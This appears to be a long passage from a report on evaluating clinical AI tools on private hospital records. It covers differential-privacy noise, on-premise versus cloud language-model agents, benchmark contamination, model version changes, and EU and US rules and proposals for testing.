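Here $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that are identical except that one is missing a single patient, and $S$ is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold in both directions. Smaller values of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with a given patient's record as without it. Someone who reads the result therefore cannot learn much about whether that patient was in the data, whatever else they know.

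For a single count, the standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 1.4 patients, however many patients the hospital has. If the hospital publishes its number of cases exactly and adds noise to the number of cases the tool found, an error of 1.4 patients shifts the sensitivity by about 5 percentage points with 30 cases and about 0.5 with 300.

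The table compares this with the ordinary error from testing a limited number of patients, assuming a tool with a true sensitivity of 90%. All errors are standard deviations.

| Cases | Error from chance | Error from added noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 4.7 points | 7.2 points |
| 300 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

With 300 cases, the noise makes almost no difference. With 30, it nearly doubles the variance of a result that was already imprecise. One time in twenty, the noise will exceed three patients and move the sensitivity by more than 10 points. The hospital might even have to report a sensitivity above 100%.

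The exact number of cases can also reveal information about a patient, as the change from 30 to 31 did. The hospital can protect this number by adding noise separately to the counts of found and missed cases. Each patient belongs to only one of those counts, so this causes no additional privacy loss, and the error in the sensitivity stays about the same.

Small hospitals can reduce the error from added noise by working together. If ten hospitals with 30 cases each add their own noise, the combined sensitivity is off by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 points if an enclave adds up their exact counts and applies the noise once. But the enclave would then publish only the total, which would hide poor results at individual hospitals.

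Testing many models on the same patients is harder, because each published count adds to the privacy loss. To keep the total at $\varepsilon = 1$ across the 41 FeTS models, the simplest method would allow each count one forty-first of that amount. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of 58 patients, nearly twice the total at a hospital with 30 cases. With only five models, the standard deviation would still be about seven patients, or 24 percentage points of sensitivity at that hospital. Methods with a slightly weaker guarantee need less noise, but it would still be too much for a useful result at a small hospital.

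Adding noise is therefore a good way to publish the combined results of a large test. A hospital with 30 cases would do better to send exact counts to a committee whose contract forbids sharing them. The committee could then see which hospitals had poor results, and the public would see only totals.

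## Language models tested inside the hospital

Hospitals want to use large language models to summarise notes, sort messages and suggest diagnoses. The strongest models usually run only on their developers' servers, so to test one on real notes, a hospital has to send them out under a contract. Notes are hard to anonymise because a name or an identifying detail can appear in any sentence.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The notes then stay in the hospital, but these models have tended to be weaker. The hospital also has to maintain the system itself, as *EHRSummarizer* (2026) points out. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) warns that dental schools and other small institutions may not be able to afford the hardware for large models. Larger hospitals can run them. *Secure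 On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a service for more than 10,000 hospital workers that runs on computers that block outgoing traffic. Enclaves like those in the new version of MedPerf could protect both the notes and a vendor's model, if the vendor agreed to use them.

### An agent that came close to GPT-5.2

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, compared four open-weight models with OpenAI's cloud-based GPT-5.2. Each model controlled an agent, a program that takes several steps on its own to complete a task. The team adapted the agent and its main test from MIRA, an earlier system that matched or beat the doctors in its own study, according to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*.

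The agent plays a doctor. A second language model plays the patient and answers questions using the patient's recorded history. The agent can also ask for an examination, a blood test or a scan report, and the software returns what the real record contains. The agent has to give one diagnosis and its reasons within ten turns. Another language model then judges whether the diagnosis matches the one in the record.

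The main test used 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions, such as appendicitis and pneumonia. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Approved researchers can download the collection.

| Model | Where it ran | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cloud | 90.7% |
| Qwen-3.5 | On site | 90.0% |
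| GLM-5 | On site | 89.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | On site | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS | On site | 85.3% |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the best local model is about four patients out of 551, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the scoring. Doctors who reviewed 181 of the cases disagreed with the automatic judge on 14 of them. The two models therefore appear about equally good at these seven conditions.

Newer cloud models may have a slightly larger lead. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports 92.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.8% for GLM-5 on 437 cases from the same benchmark, using a different judge. On 109 added cases, the two models scored 87.3% and 86.4%.

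### Harder cases and smaller computers

Zhang and colleagues used data-centre graphics processors, which many hospitals do not have. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller version of Qwen-3.5 that runs on a single-processor machine. It still got 84% of the same 551 cases right.

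The small model did far worse on VivaBench, a set of difficult cases from many specialties. It got 48% of 274 cases right, compared with 67% for a larger local model and 73% for a cloud model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the full-sized Qwen-3.5 scored 72% on all 990 VivaBench cases. The two samples differ, but the results suggest that the size of the model a hospital can afford matters more than whether it runs on site. Most of the gap between small and large models would not appear in a test on common emergencies.

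Qiu and colleagues also used private records from their own hospital, West China Hospital in Chengdu. The small model correctly identified the type of liver cancer in 92% of 181 patients. But the records included radiologists' conclusions, many of which named a diagnosis. When the researchers removed those conclusions, accuracy fell to 86%. Of the 181 patients, 156 had the more common type, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 86%.

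The model did show some skill on a larger set of 514 patients in which the rarer type was deliberately made more common. With full records it scored 80%, compared with 63% for always giving the more common answer.

Neither liver test included a cloud model, which is a common gap. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* also compared only open-weight models, because the institution's privacy rules barred sending records to proprietary ones. Comparisons between cloud and local models therefore tend to rely on data that hospitals can share, which may not resemble a hospital's own notes.

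### Half the cases, with three mistakes

An average accuracy of 90% is too low for an agent to work without a doctor checking its diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that a particular diagnosis was safe to accept. The best sign was consistency, which they measured by running each case five times and comparing how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning.

At a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%) and was right in 98.9% of them. It passed the rest to doctors.

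| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 269 | 3 |
| Agent passes to a doctor | 230 | 49 |

These figures come from GLM-4.5-Air, which was not the most accurate model. The 95% interval for the error rate among the accepted cases is about 0.4% to 3.2%, so a hospital handling 10,000 such cases might expect 40 to 320 wrong diagnoses. Whether that is safe depends on which diagnoses are wrong, and three errors are too few to judge.

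Consistent answers don't indicate accuracy when the agent makes the same mistake every time. On VivaBench, it repeatedly settled on a familiar disease and overlooked the finding that ruled it out. At the best threshold the team tried there, the agent kept 32% of cases and got one in ten of them wrong.

The right threshold also depends on the set-up. At 0.85, changing the software that compares the diagnoses raised the share of cases the agent kept from 63% to 74% without improving accuracy. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own patients, as with sepsis scores.

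Qiu and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when an agent may act alone. The hospital picks a threshold that accepts half of its test cases, and lets the agent act alone only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy on those cases is at least 95%. With no errors, this takes at least 52 accepted cases. If the agent makes one mistake in 60, the bound is 92.9% and doctors continue to review everything. The small model never passed reliably on the cases from many specialties, so the rule sent all of those cases to doctors.

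They also found a signal that takes about a fifth of the computing of five runs. The same model reads the collected evidence, without seeing the proposed diagnosis, and rates whether it is enough to support a diagnosis. In the half of the 551 emergency cases with the highest ratings, 98.9% of the diagnoses were correct.

### Urgent messages at Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham compared how well six models picked out the urgent messages among 1,303 that patients had sent through its online portal. Bruce (2026) reports in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* that one locally run model matched the cloud tools, and that GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages. The 95% interval for GPT-5's sensitivity is about 97% to 100%.

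A model that flagged every message would also miss none, so the number of false alarms matters. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, gives these figures for what appears to be an earlier stage of the same work, with 503 messages to an epilepsy clinic. Five neurologists labelled each message. The table covers the 384 on which all five agreed, of which only 13 were urgent.

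| Model | Where it ran | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 100% | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Cloud | 100% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 100% | 94% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | On site | 100% | 94% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | On site | 100% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | On site | 69% | 98% | 53% |

The local models differed more from each other than the best of them did from the cloud models. A hospital that tested only GPT-OSS 20B might wrongly conclude that local models are unsafe for this task.

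Leaving out the messages on which the neurologists disagreed makes the task easier. When the researchers used the majority's label for all 503 messages, GPT-5's specificity fell to 79% and GPT-OSS 20B's sensitivity to 57%.

The hospital could send these messages to the cloud because it had first removed the patients' identities. Live messages would identify patients, so using a cloud model in the clinic would still require a suitable contract. The models also received only the text of each message, without the patient's history, which might change how urgent the message is.

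### Why private notes make a better test

A language model's training text may include the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. That text can include published cases along with their diagnoses, and a model that has memorised a diagnosis can give it without working it out.

Suppose two models take a test of 500 questions. The first model's training data included 100 of them, and it gets all of those right, plus 70% of the other 400, for a total of 380. The second model's training data included none of them, and it gets 74% right, or 370. The first model scores higher, although the second would do better on new patients.

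VivaBench is at particular risk because its cases come from published medical reports, which are likely to be in models' training data. The MIMIC-IV records are safer, because researchers must sign an agreement to get them. But many researchers hold copies, and outsiders cannot check what a developer trained on. A hospital's own notes have usually never left its systems, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them.

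The DRAGON benchmark tests models on private Dutch clinical reports stored on a central platform. Developers submit their models, the platform runs them, and the developers get scores without seeing the reports. This resembles MedPerf, except that DRAGON keeps the reports in one place. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would have to hand over a copy to take part, so the method suits open-weight models better.

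*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Stanford set of 35 benchmarks that use both private and public data and cover 121 clinical tasks, from supporting diagnoses to writing notes. Of these benchmarks, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) counts 14 as public, seven as requiring approval and 14 as private, some of them because the data belong to one organisation.

The mixture of public and private benchmarks allows a rough check for contamination. If a model ranks first on the public benchmarks and fifth on the private ones, one possible reason is that it memorised the public answers. The check cannot prove this, because the public and private tasks also differ in content.

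Private test data can lose the advantage of being new to the model, because each test of a cloud model sends the questions, though not the correct answers, to the vendor's servers. A contract can forbid the vendor to train on the questions, but the hospital cannot easily confirm that the vendor complies. Using recent notes helps, because a model cannot have trained on notes written after its training ended.

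### Answers that outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the hospital can read a private test's questions or answers. This is a drawback because the recorded answers can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that in 4.4% of the cases that doctors reviewed, the agent's diagnosis was clinically valid even though it disagreed with the record. One patient's scan report pointed to epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, and the agent gave that diagnosis. The hospital's billing codes had no entry for the condition, so the record listed diverticulitis and the automatic scoring marked the agent wrong.

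Doctors could find this error because the researchers had the full text. When a model is scored on private notes, the labels are open to the same doubt as those for the FeTS scans that stayed at the hospitals. A difference of one or two points between models on such a test means little unless someone has checked the labels.

Hospitals can still publish the prompt, the scoring rules and how often their doctors agreed with one another. Moura Junior and colleagues did this, reporting that all five neurologists agreed on the urgency of only 76% of messages. A hospital could also invite an outside doctor to review a random sample on its premises.

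### When the vendor changes the model

As with imaging tools, a language model's score for one version may not hold for the next, even if the name stays the same. The score also depends on the model's settings and the prompt. In the benchmark above, four models tested in an identical agent had scores ranging from 85% to 90%.

Cloud vendors can update a model without the hospital noticing, or withdraw the version it tested. Moura Junior and colleagues could not fix GPT-5 Mini's settings, so its answers might have varied slightly between runs. A local model avoids most of these problems because the hospital can freeze it and keep track of versions, as *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) notes. The hospital's notes will still change as staff adopt new templates and treatments.

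Published results also age quickly. Bruce's report on GPT-5 appeared in December 2026, three months after Zhang and colleagues had published results for GPT-5.2.

The best protection is for the hospital to test each new version of the model on the same private notes, with checked answers. The hospital should compare the versions note by note. In an invented example, the old version was right on 450 of 500 notes and the new one on 432.

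| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 420 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 38 |

Only the 42 notes on which the versions differ can show which is better. If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than one time in a hundred. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to chance, even though the separate 95% intervals for the two scores, 87% to 92% and 83% to 89%, overlap. The hospital should keep the old version if it can, and a doctor should read the 30 new mistakes, since they may all concern the same kind of patient.

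This works only if the vendor announces the change. A hospital using a cloud model could rerun a small part of the test weekly to detect unannounced changes.

### A trial that nobody supervised

Doctors can try these tools before their hospital has tested them. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (November 2026) reported that Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, had blocked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions. It did so when it learned that a doctor had typed details from over 100 patients' records into the tool. Monument's chief information officer then faced objections to the block.

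More than 100 cases would have been enough for a modest local test, given a record of the tool's answers and a reference standard to compare them with. A doctor asking questions during a working day normally produces neither. The patients' information went to an outside company, and there is no sign that the hospital learned how accurate the tool was.

Such use is now widespread. ICT&health cites a study of 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The study did not establish whether the answers were accurate or how often clinicians acted on them.

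*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a more controlled approach at a European university hospital. The hospital built an assistant on an open-weight model inside its own network and gave it to 28 physicians for a month. After that pilot, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The notes stayed in the hospital, and the hospital could see how people used the tool. Most of this evidence concerns use, and little of it shows whether the answers were right. Users also sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, so Yuksel recommends adding automatic monitoring.

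Monument Health's block may not stop a determined doctor from using a phone instead. An approved tool, with a log that the hospital can sample and score, would deal with the privacy problem and produce the test data that the unsupervised trial did not.

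## The European Health Data Space: testing in secure environments

The original version of MedPerf sends a model to each hospital, whereas the European Union (EU) is building a system that brings coded copies of the records to a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where approved outsiders can analyse records but cannot take them away. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) established this system, the European Health Data Space (EHDS). One part of it helps patients and doctors see records across borders. Another part covers secondary use, which means using records for something other than the care that produced them, including testing AI tools. Applications for secondary use open on 26 March 2029. Until then, a hospital that wants to test a tool works under general data protection law.

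### What the GDPR requires of a hospital today

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs two justifications to test clinical AI on patient records. The first is a legal basis, which any organisation needs to use personal data. Public hospitals usually rely on their public task, and private ones may rely on their legitimate interests. The second is an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data. The most suitable exceptions cover the management of health services, the quality and safety of care and medical devices, and scientific research. Explicit consent would also qualify, but few hospitals could collect it from thousands of past patients.

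These exceptions depend partly on national law, and countries may add their own conditions for health data. The same silent run may therefore need outside approval in one country but only an internal decision in another.

The hospital may use only the records needed for the test, and a sample-size calculation is a good way to show how many that is. A hospital that wants to know a tool's sensitivity to within about four percentage points can justify using the records of 300 patients with the condition.

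The GDPR also requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, so most tests on thousands of records will need one. The Royal Free did its assessment only after sending its records. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, a hospital must consult its data protection authority before starting the test.

The vendor's legal duties depend on what data it receives and how it uses them. If its software runs inside the hospital and only totals come back, the vendor handles no personal data. If it runs the tool on its own servers, it is the hospital's processor and needs a contract that limits it to the hospital's instructions. If it keeps the records to improve its product, it becomes a controller, responsible for its own use of the data, and needs a legal basis for that use.

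### Coded records and *EDPS v SRB*

Hospitals often pseudonymise patient records before sending them to an outside tester, which means they replace patients' names with codes and keep the key. In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered whether pseudonymised records still count as personal data for someone without the key.

The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected from the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It sent coded comments to its contractor Deloitte but had not listed Deloitte as a recipient, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed to inform people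 properly.

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that whether coded data counts as personal data depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). The duty to tell people who will receive their data, however, depends on the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The case arose under the rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR has identical definitions (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

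A hospital that sends coded stroke scans to an outside laboratory is still handling personal data, because it holds the key linking the codes to patients. It needs a legal basis for sending the scans, and it must tell patients that outside testers may receive them. Under the ruling, the laboratory might fall outside the GDPR if it could not reasonably identify anyone. This would be hard to show for head scans, because software can reconstruct a face from them, and easier for a table of risk scores and diagnoses with ages in broad bands.

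The law may still change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a wider revision of the digital rules. They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Who may use the records, and for what

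Under the EHDS, hospitals and other holders of health data must supply records when a health data access body asks for them. Each country must appoint at least one of these public authorities. An access body may approve data use only for purposes listed in the Regulation. One such purpose is research that improves public health or the quality and safety of care, which expressly includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". Companies can apply for this purpose, but only public bodies can apply for some others, such as official statistics.

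The Regulation also bans some uses, including marketing and setting insurance premiums. A vendor allowed to test its stroke tool on hospital records could not also search them for hospitals that might buy it.

The access body must supply anonymised records unless the applicant shows that they are not enough for the purpose, in which case it can supply coded ones. Only people named in the permit may enter the secure processing environment. Each has a personal account, and the system logs what they do. Applicants list the software and computing power they need, which gives a vendor a way to bring in its model.

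Staff at the access body check every download, and only non-personal data may leave the secure environment. Counts of true and false positives and histograms of scores in wide bands would normally pass. Scores for individual patients would have to stay inside. A new threshold is a single number and should pass easily. A retrained model is harder to clear because its weights may retain traces of the records, and the access body would have to decide whether the weights count as personal data. Anyone who takes personal data out, or tries to identify a patient, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

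An applicant who needs only totals can make a simpler request without seeing the records. For example, a hospital could ask what share of emergency head scans show a blocked artery and use the answer to estimate a tool's positive predictive value before buying it.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set technical rules for secure environments and templates for applications |
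| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of health records, data from medical devices and disease registries |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can connect to the cross-border network |

### A stroke tool in three countries

Suppose a vendor based in country A has a tool that looks for blocked arteries on head scans. In April 2029 the vendor decides to test the tool on records from countries A, B and C. It wants records for 1,000 patients from each country, 100 with a blocked artery and 900 without.

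The vendor submits one application to the access body in country A, and the network forwards it to the other two. In it, the vendor describes the test, names the staff who will see the scans and gives its legal basis under the GDPR, probably legitimate interests. The vendor also explains why anonymised scans are unsuitable. Removing the face from each scan would protect patients better, but it might change how the tool processes the image.

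Each access body then decides separately. It may recognise another body's permit but does not have to, so the vendor could end up with records from only two countries. After approval, the access bodies ask the hospitals for the records, prepare them and load them into a secure environment. The Regulation sets a time limit for each step.

| Step | Usual limit | Limit with extensions |
|---|---|---|
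| Access bodies decide | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals supply the records | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access bodies prepare the records | 2 months | 2 months, or longer if they specify it |
| Vendor can start | December 2029 | June 2030 or later |

If each country uses its own environment, the vendor installs the same version of the tool three times and takes out three sets of counts. Two or more countries can instead ask the European Commission to host the records in one environment. The vendor could then compare the scores of patients in different countries and calculate a pooled AUROC directly. The four American health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model could not do this.

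Suppose there are 100 blocked arteries in each country's scans, and the tool finds 92 in country A, 90 in country B and 78 in country C. If the tool were equally good everywhere, chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a hundred. The vendor's staff can open the 22 scans that the tool missed in country C. They may find that most came from one scanner model, or that the hospitals' diagnoses were wrong. The organisers of the FeTS challenge could not do this for the scans that stayed at the hospitals.

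The vendor must publish its results, in anonymous form, within 18 months of finishing, though the access body can extend this deadline. The access body deletes the records within six months of the permit's end.

### Patients who opt out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Countries may let public bodies override an opt-out for some purposes, such as important research, but a vendor testing its own product could not normally use that exception.

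An opt-out does not affect existing permits. A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. Someone who opts out a month after the vendor gets its permit could therefore stay in the test data for years.

Opt-outs could also distort a test, though probably not by much. Suppose 1,000 patients have a blocked artery, and the tool finds 95% of the blockages in the 800 older patients but only 80% in the 200 younger ones, for an overall sensitivity of 92%. If half of the younger patients and none of the older ones opt out, the measured sensitivity is 93.3%, so even a very uneven opt-out changes the result by little more than one percentage point. The effect on small groups would be greater. If half of a group of 20 patients opted out, too few would remain to judge how well the tool works for that group.

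### What the scheme could improve

The main advantage of a secure environment is that one team can apply the same rules to every country's records, and one panel of experts can label all the scans. This would remove many of the differences that made the sepsis results hard to compare.

Outsiders can also check the work. A vendor can ask to extend its permit so that a journal's reviewers can see the data, and anyone who corrects a label can send the correction back to the hospital. Access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, so a vendor cannot easily hide a test with a poor result. MedPerf leaves decisions about disclosure to the committee's rules and to each hospital.

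Small hospitals gain too, because their few cases can count towards a larger test. A long permit would let a vendor test every new version on the same scans, but repeated tuning to those scans would make the results look too good.

### Objections to the scheme

Uneven data is probably the hardest problem. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Regulation's preamble that many datasets are not harmonised, which makes cross-border research difficult. Datasets that hospitals built with public money must carry a quality label, but a poor grade does not exclude them. The vendor in the example could apply two years before hospitals' record systems have to handle scans and discharge reports in a common European format. Most scans already share an international file format, so the larger risk is that hospitals record the diagnosis differently. The vendor would be wise to pay for new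 diagnostic labels.

During the wait of eight to 14 months, hospitals may upgrade their scanners, as Aberdeen did with its mammography machines. The vendor would then test the tool on images that the hospitals no longer produce.

Fees may cover the costs of the access body and of the hospitals that prepare the records. Countries can choose whether to give discounts to universities and very small companies. Applicants see an estimate first and can withdraw. A large vendor will be able to afford the fees more easily than a small one or a hospital that wants an independent check.

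National differences will shrink but not disappear. Countries can no longer require patients' consent for secondary use of ordinary health records under the scheme. They can still add safeguards for genetic data and biobanks, and access bodies may handle applications from public institutions before those from companies.

Patients' trust is harder to predict. Some patients will object to a company using their scans without asking, even if the scans are coded, and a breach at an access body could expose records from many hospitals. But a public register of permits gives patients far more information than the Royal Free's patients had. Access bodies could also run the analysis on encrypted hardware like that in the new version of MedPerf.

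An EHDS test is better suited to choosing between tools than to deciding whether a hospital should start using one. Even after a perfect test, each hospital would still need to check the tool itself. With 100 stroke patients from 20 hospitals, each hospital contributes about five, too few for a result of its own. The test also would not show whether the tool works with a hospital's live systems. In Toronto, the kidney model failed because new images arrived in a different file format, and an access body that converts all scans to one format could hide that kind of fault.

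A country can bring the two kinds of testing closer together by designating a large hospital as a trusted data holder. The hospital then assesses applications to use its records and hosts those records in its own secure environment. Outsiders would test the tool on records that the hospital still controls, though the access body makes the final decision on each permit.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on AI tools it classes as high-risk, including most diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device. These duties were due to start for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, moved the date to 2 August 2028.

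Three of the duties encourage testing where a tool is used. Vendors must test on data that represents the intended patients and takes account of the setting, including its geography. An EHDS permit would be one way to get such data. Hospitals must monitor a tool according to its instructions, and stop using it and report the problem if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Vendors must collect and analyse data on how their tools perform throughout the tools' lifetimes, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for their monitoring plans. Device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

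None of this requires a hospital to test a tool locally before using it. But a hospital cannot tell that a tool is getting worse unless it knows how well the tool worked at first, so a local test is the sensible way to prepare for monitoring.

Since July 2026, the amended Act has also allowed hospitals to use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnic origin, to check a tool for bias, if the check is strictly necessary and other data would not do. The hospital may not pass that data to anyone else, so it has to run the check itself. Vendors will be able to test high-risk medical tools in hospitals before selling them, subject to the Act's safeguards and the existing rules for medical devices.

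The new duties will not apply to many tools for some time. A tool already on the market on 2 August 2028 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The duty to use representative test data may also change before it takes effect. The Commission can lift some of the Act's requirements where device law gives equal protection, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power covers the rules on test data but not those on monitoring. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Device makers want this change because they would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules. The *AI Digital Health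 Newsletter* from their trade association, MedTech Europe, calls the revision of device law "the critical vehicle" for their concerns. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

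## The United States: testing by each hospital or by shared laboratories

The United States has no counterpart to the European Health Data Space, and no federal rule requires a hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients before using it. In late 2023, researchers proposed two ways to fill this gap. Every hospital would repeatedly test its own tools, or a national network of laboratories would test them for all hospitals. The laboratories never opened in the form their backers planned, and individual hospitals still do most of the testing, unevenly.

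### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should test models itself. They object to treating a model as proven everywhere after testing it on records from one or two outside hospitals. Researchers often pick those records because they are available, whether or not they resemble the patients of the hospitals that will buy the tool. The result describes one population at one time, while companies sell the same model across many regions. Accuracy also doesn't show that a tool is useful, because usefulness depends on how staff respond to its alerts, which differs between hospitals.

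Under their proposal, a hospital would run the model on past records, then silently on current patients. It would adjust the model using data from the silent run, switch it on, and keep checking it for as long as it stayed in use. Software companies already monitor and retrain their own models this way. A hospital without suitable past records could start with the silent run. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the argument, gives the example of a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, which researchers adapted to COVID-19 with a few weeks of data.

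Youssef and colleagues argue that a model need not work everywhere. Many models use what they call operational inputs, meaning information about how a hospital delivers care, such as antibiotic orders, which Epic's first sepsis model used. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also note that Epic moved towards their view when it decided to fit its second sepsis model to each hospital.

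This is convincing for readmissions, which depend on local clinics and discharge habits as much as on disease, but less so for a tool that reads scans, since a lung clot is the same condition in Durham and Mumbai. If a clot detector works in one city and fails in the other, something is wrong with the tool or the images, and hospitals elsewhere would want to know.

*All models are local* goes further and suggests that external validation may not be necessary. The chest X-ray experiments count against that, because the pneumonia model's shortcut only became apparent when the model was tested at another hospital.

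The adjustment step is also difficult. A hospital that retrains a model on its silent-run data has to test the new version on fresh patients, as the Toronto kidney team did. The hospital may not be allowed to retrain the model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a vendor get a list of planned changes approved in advance. Awais and Rehman stress that these changes follow the vendor's specifications, so a hospital cannot make up its own.

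### What one hospital can miss

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* objects that having each provider run its own laboratory would put smaller systems at a clear disadvantage, because small hospitals have few cases and few staff. Even rich hospitals struggle with oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. An executive at a company that sells monitoring software told Fierce Healthcare that health systems were going from 50 tools to 100 to 300.

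Testing hospital by hospital can also miss a fault that affects every hospital. Suppose a vendor advertises a sensitivity of 90% for its clot detector, but the true figure is 80% at all 20 hospitals that use it. Each hospital tests it on 30 patients with a clot, and a typical one finds that the tool caught 24. The 95% interval for 24 out of 30 is 63% to 91%, so that hospital cannot rule out the vendor's figure. The hospitals' combined result would be 480 out of 600, with an interval of 77% to 83%, which rules out the advertised 90%. If they never combine their results, the vendor can keep selling the tool with the same claim.

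Nothing obliges hospitals to share their test results, so when one rejects a tool after a silent run, the next has to test it from scratch. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, describes a partial remedy. ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, now lets health care providers report AI-related risks through its network. That should help with errors that staff notice, but they may not notice if a clot-detection tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, because each missed clot looks like an ordinary miss.

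### The plan for assurance laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposed testing tools centrally. It argued that the country had plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no public, nationwide way to carry out the evaluations. Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, who had written the letter on local validation with Youssef, also co-wrote this paper, so at least some supporters thought local validation and central testing were compatible.

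The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospital systems, technology companies and patient groups, took up the plan. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that the coalition expected about 30 laboratories and that its chief executive, Brian Anderson, promised a public registry of report cards. CHAI said that the laboratories would evaluate a model before, during and after its deployment in a hospital. It also said that the laboratories were not part of any government regulatory process.

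A laboratory of this kind could have answered the question in the invented clot case with one test of 600 patients, and a small hospital could have read the result for free. It could also have tested Epic's first sepsis model before hundreds of hospitals started using it. But it could not have warned Aberdeen's screening service that the service's X-ray machines would cause Mia to recall nearly half the women.

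### Why the plan failed

The first objections came from start-ups and their investors. Reader (2024) quoted Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who pointed out that several of the organisations chosen to review tools ran AI incubators and could end up judging their competitors. Yoo's firm had an obvious interest, but the worry was reasonable. Mount Sinai, which later supplied records for the coalition's first testing partnership, was an investor in the company that ran it.

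Republican members of Congress objected to the government's role. Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* quotes a letter in which four of them warned the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that the laboratories would lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Two HHS officials, one of them from the FDA, had joined the coalition's board as non-voting members, and both resigned in July 2024.

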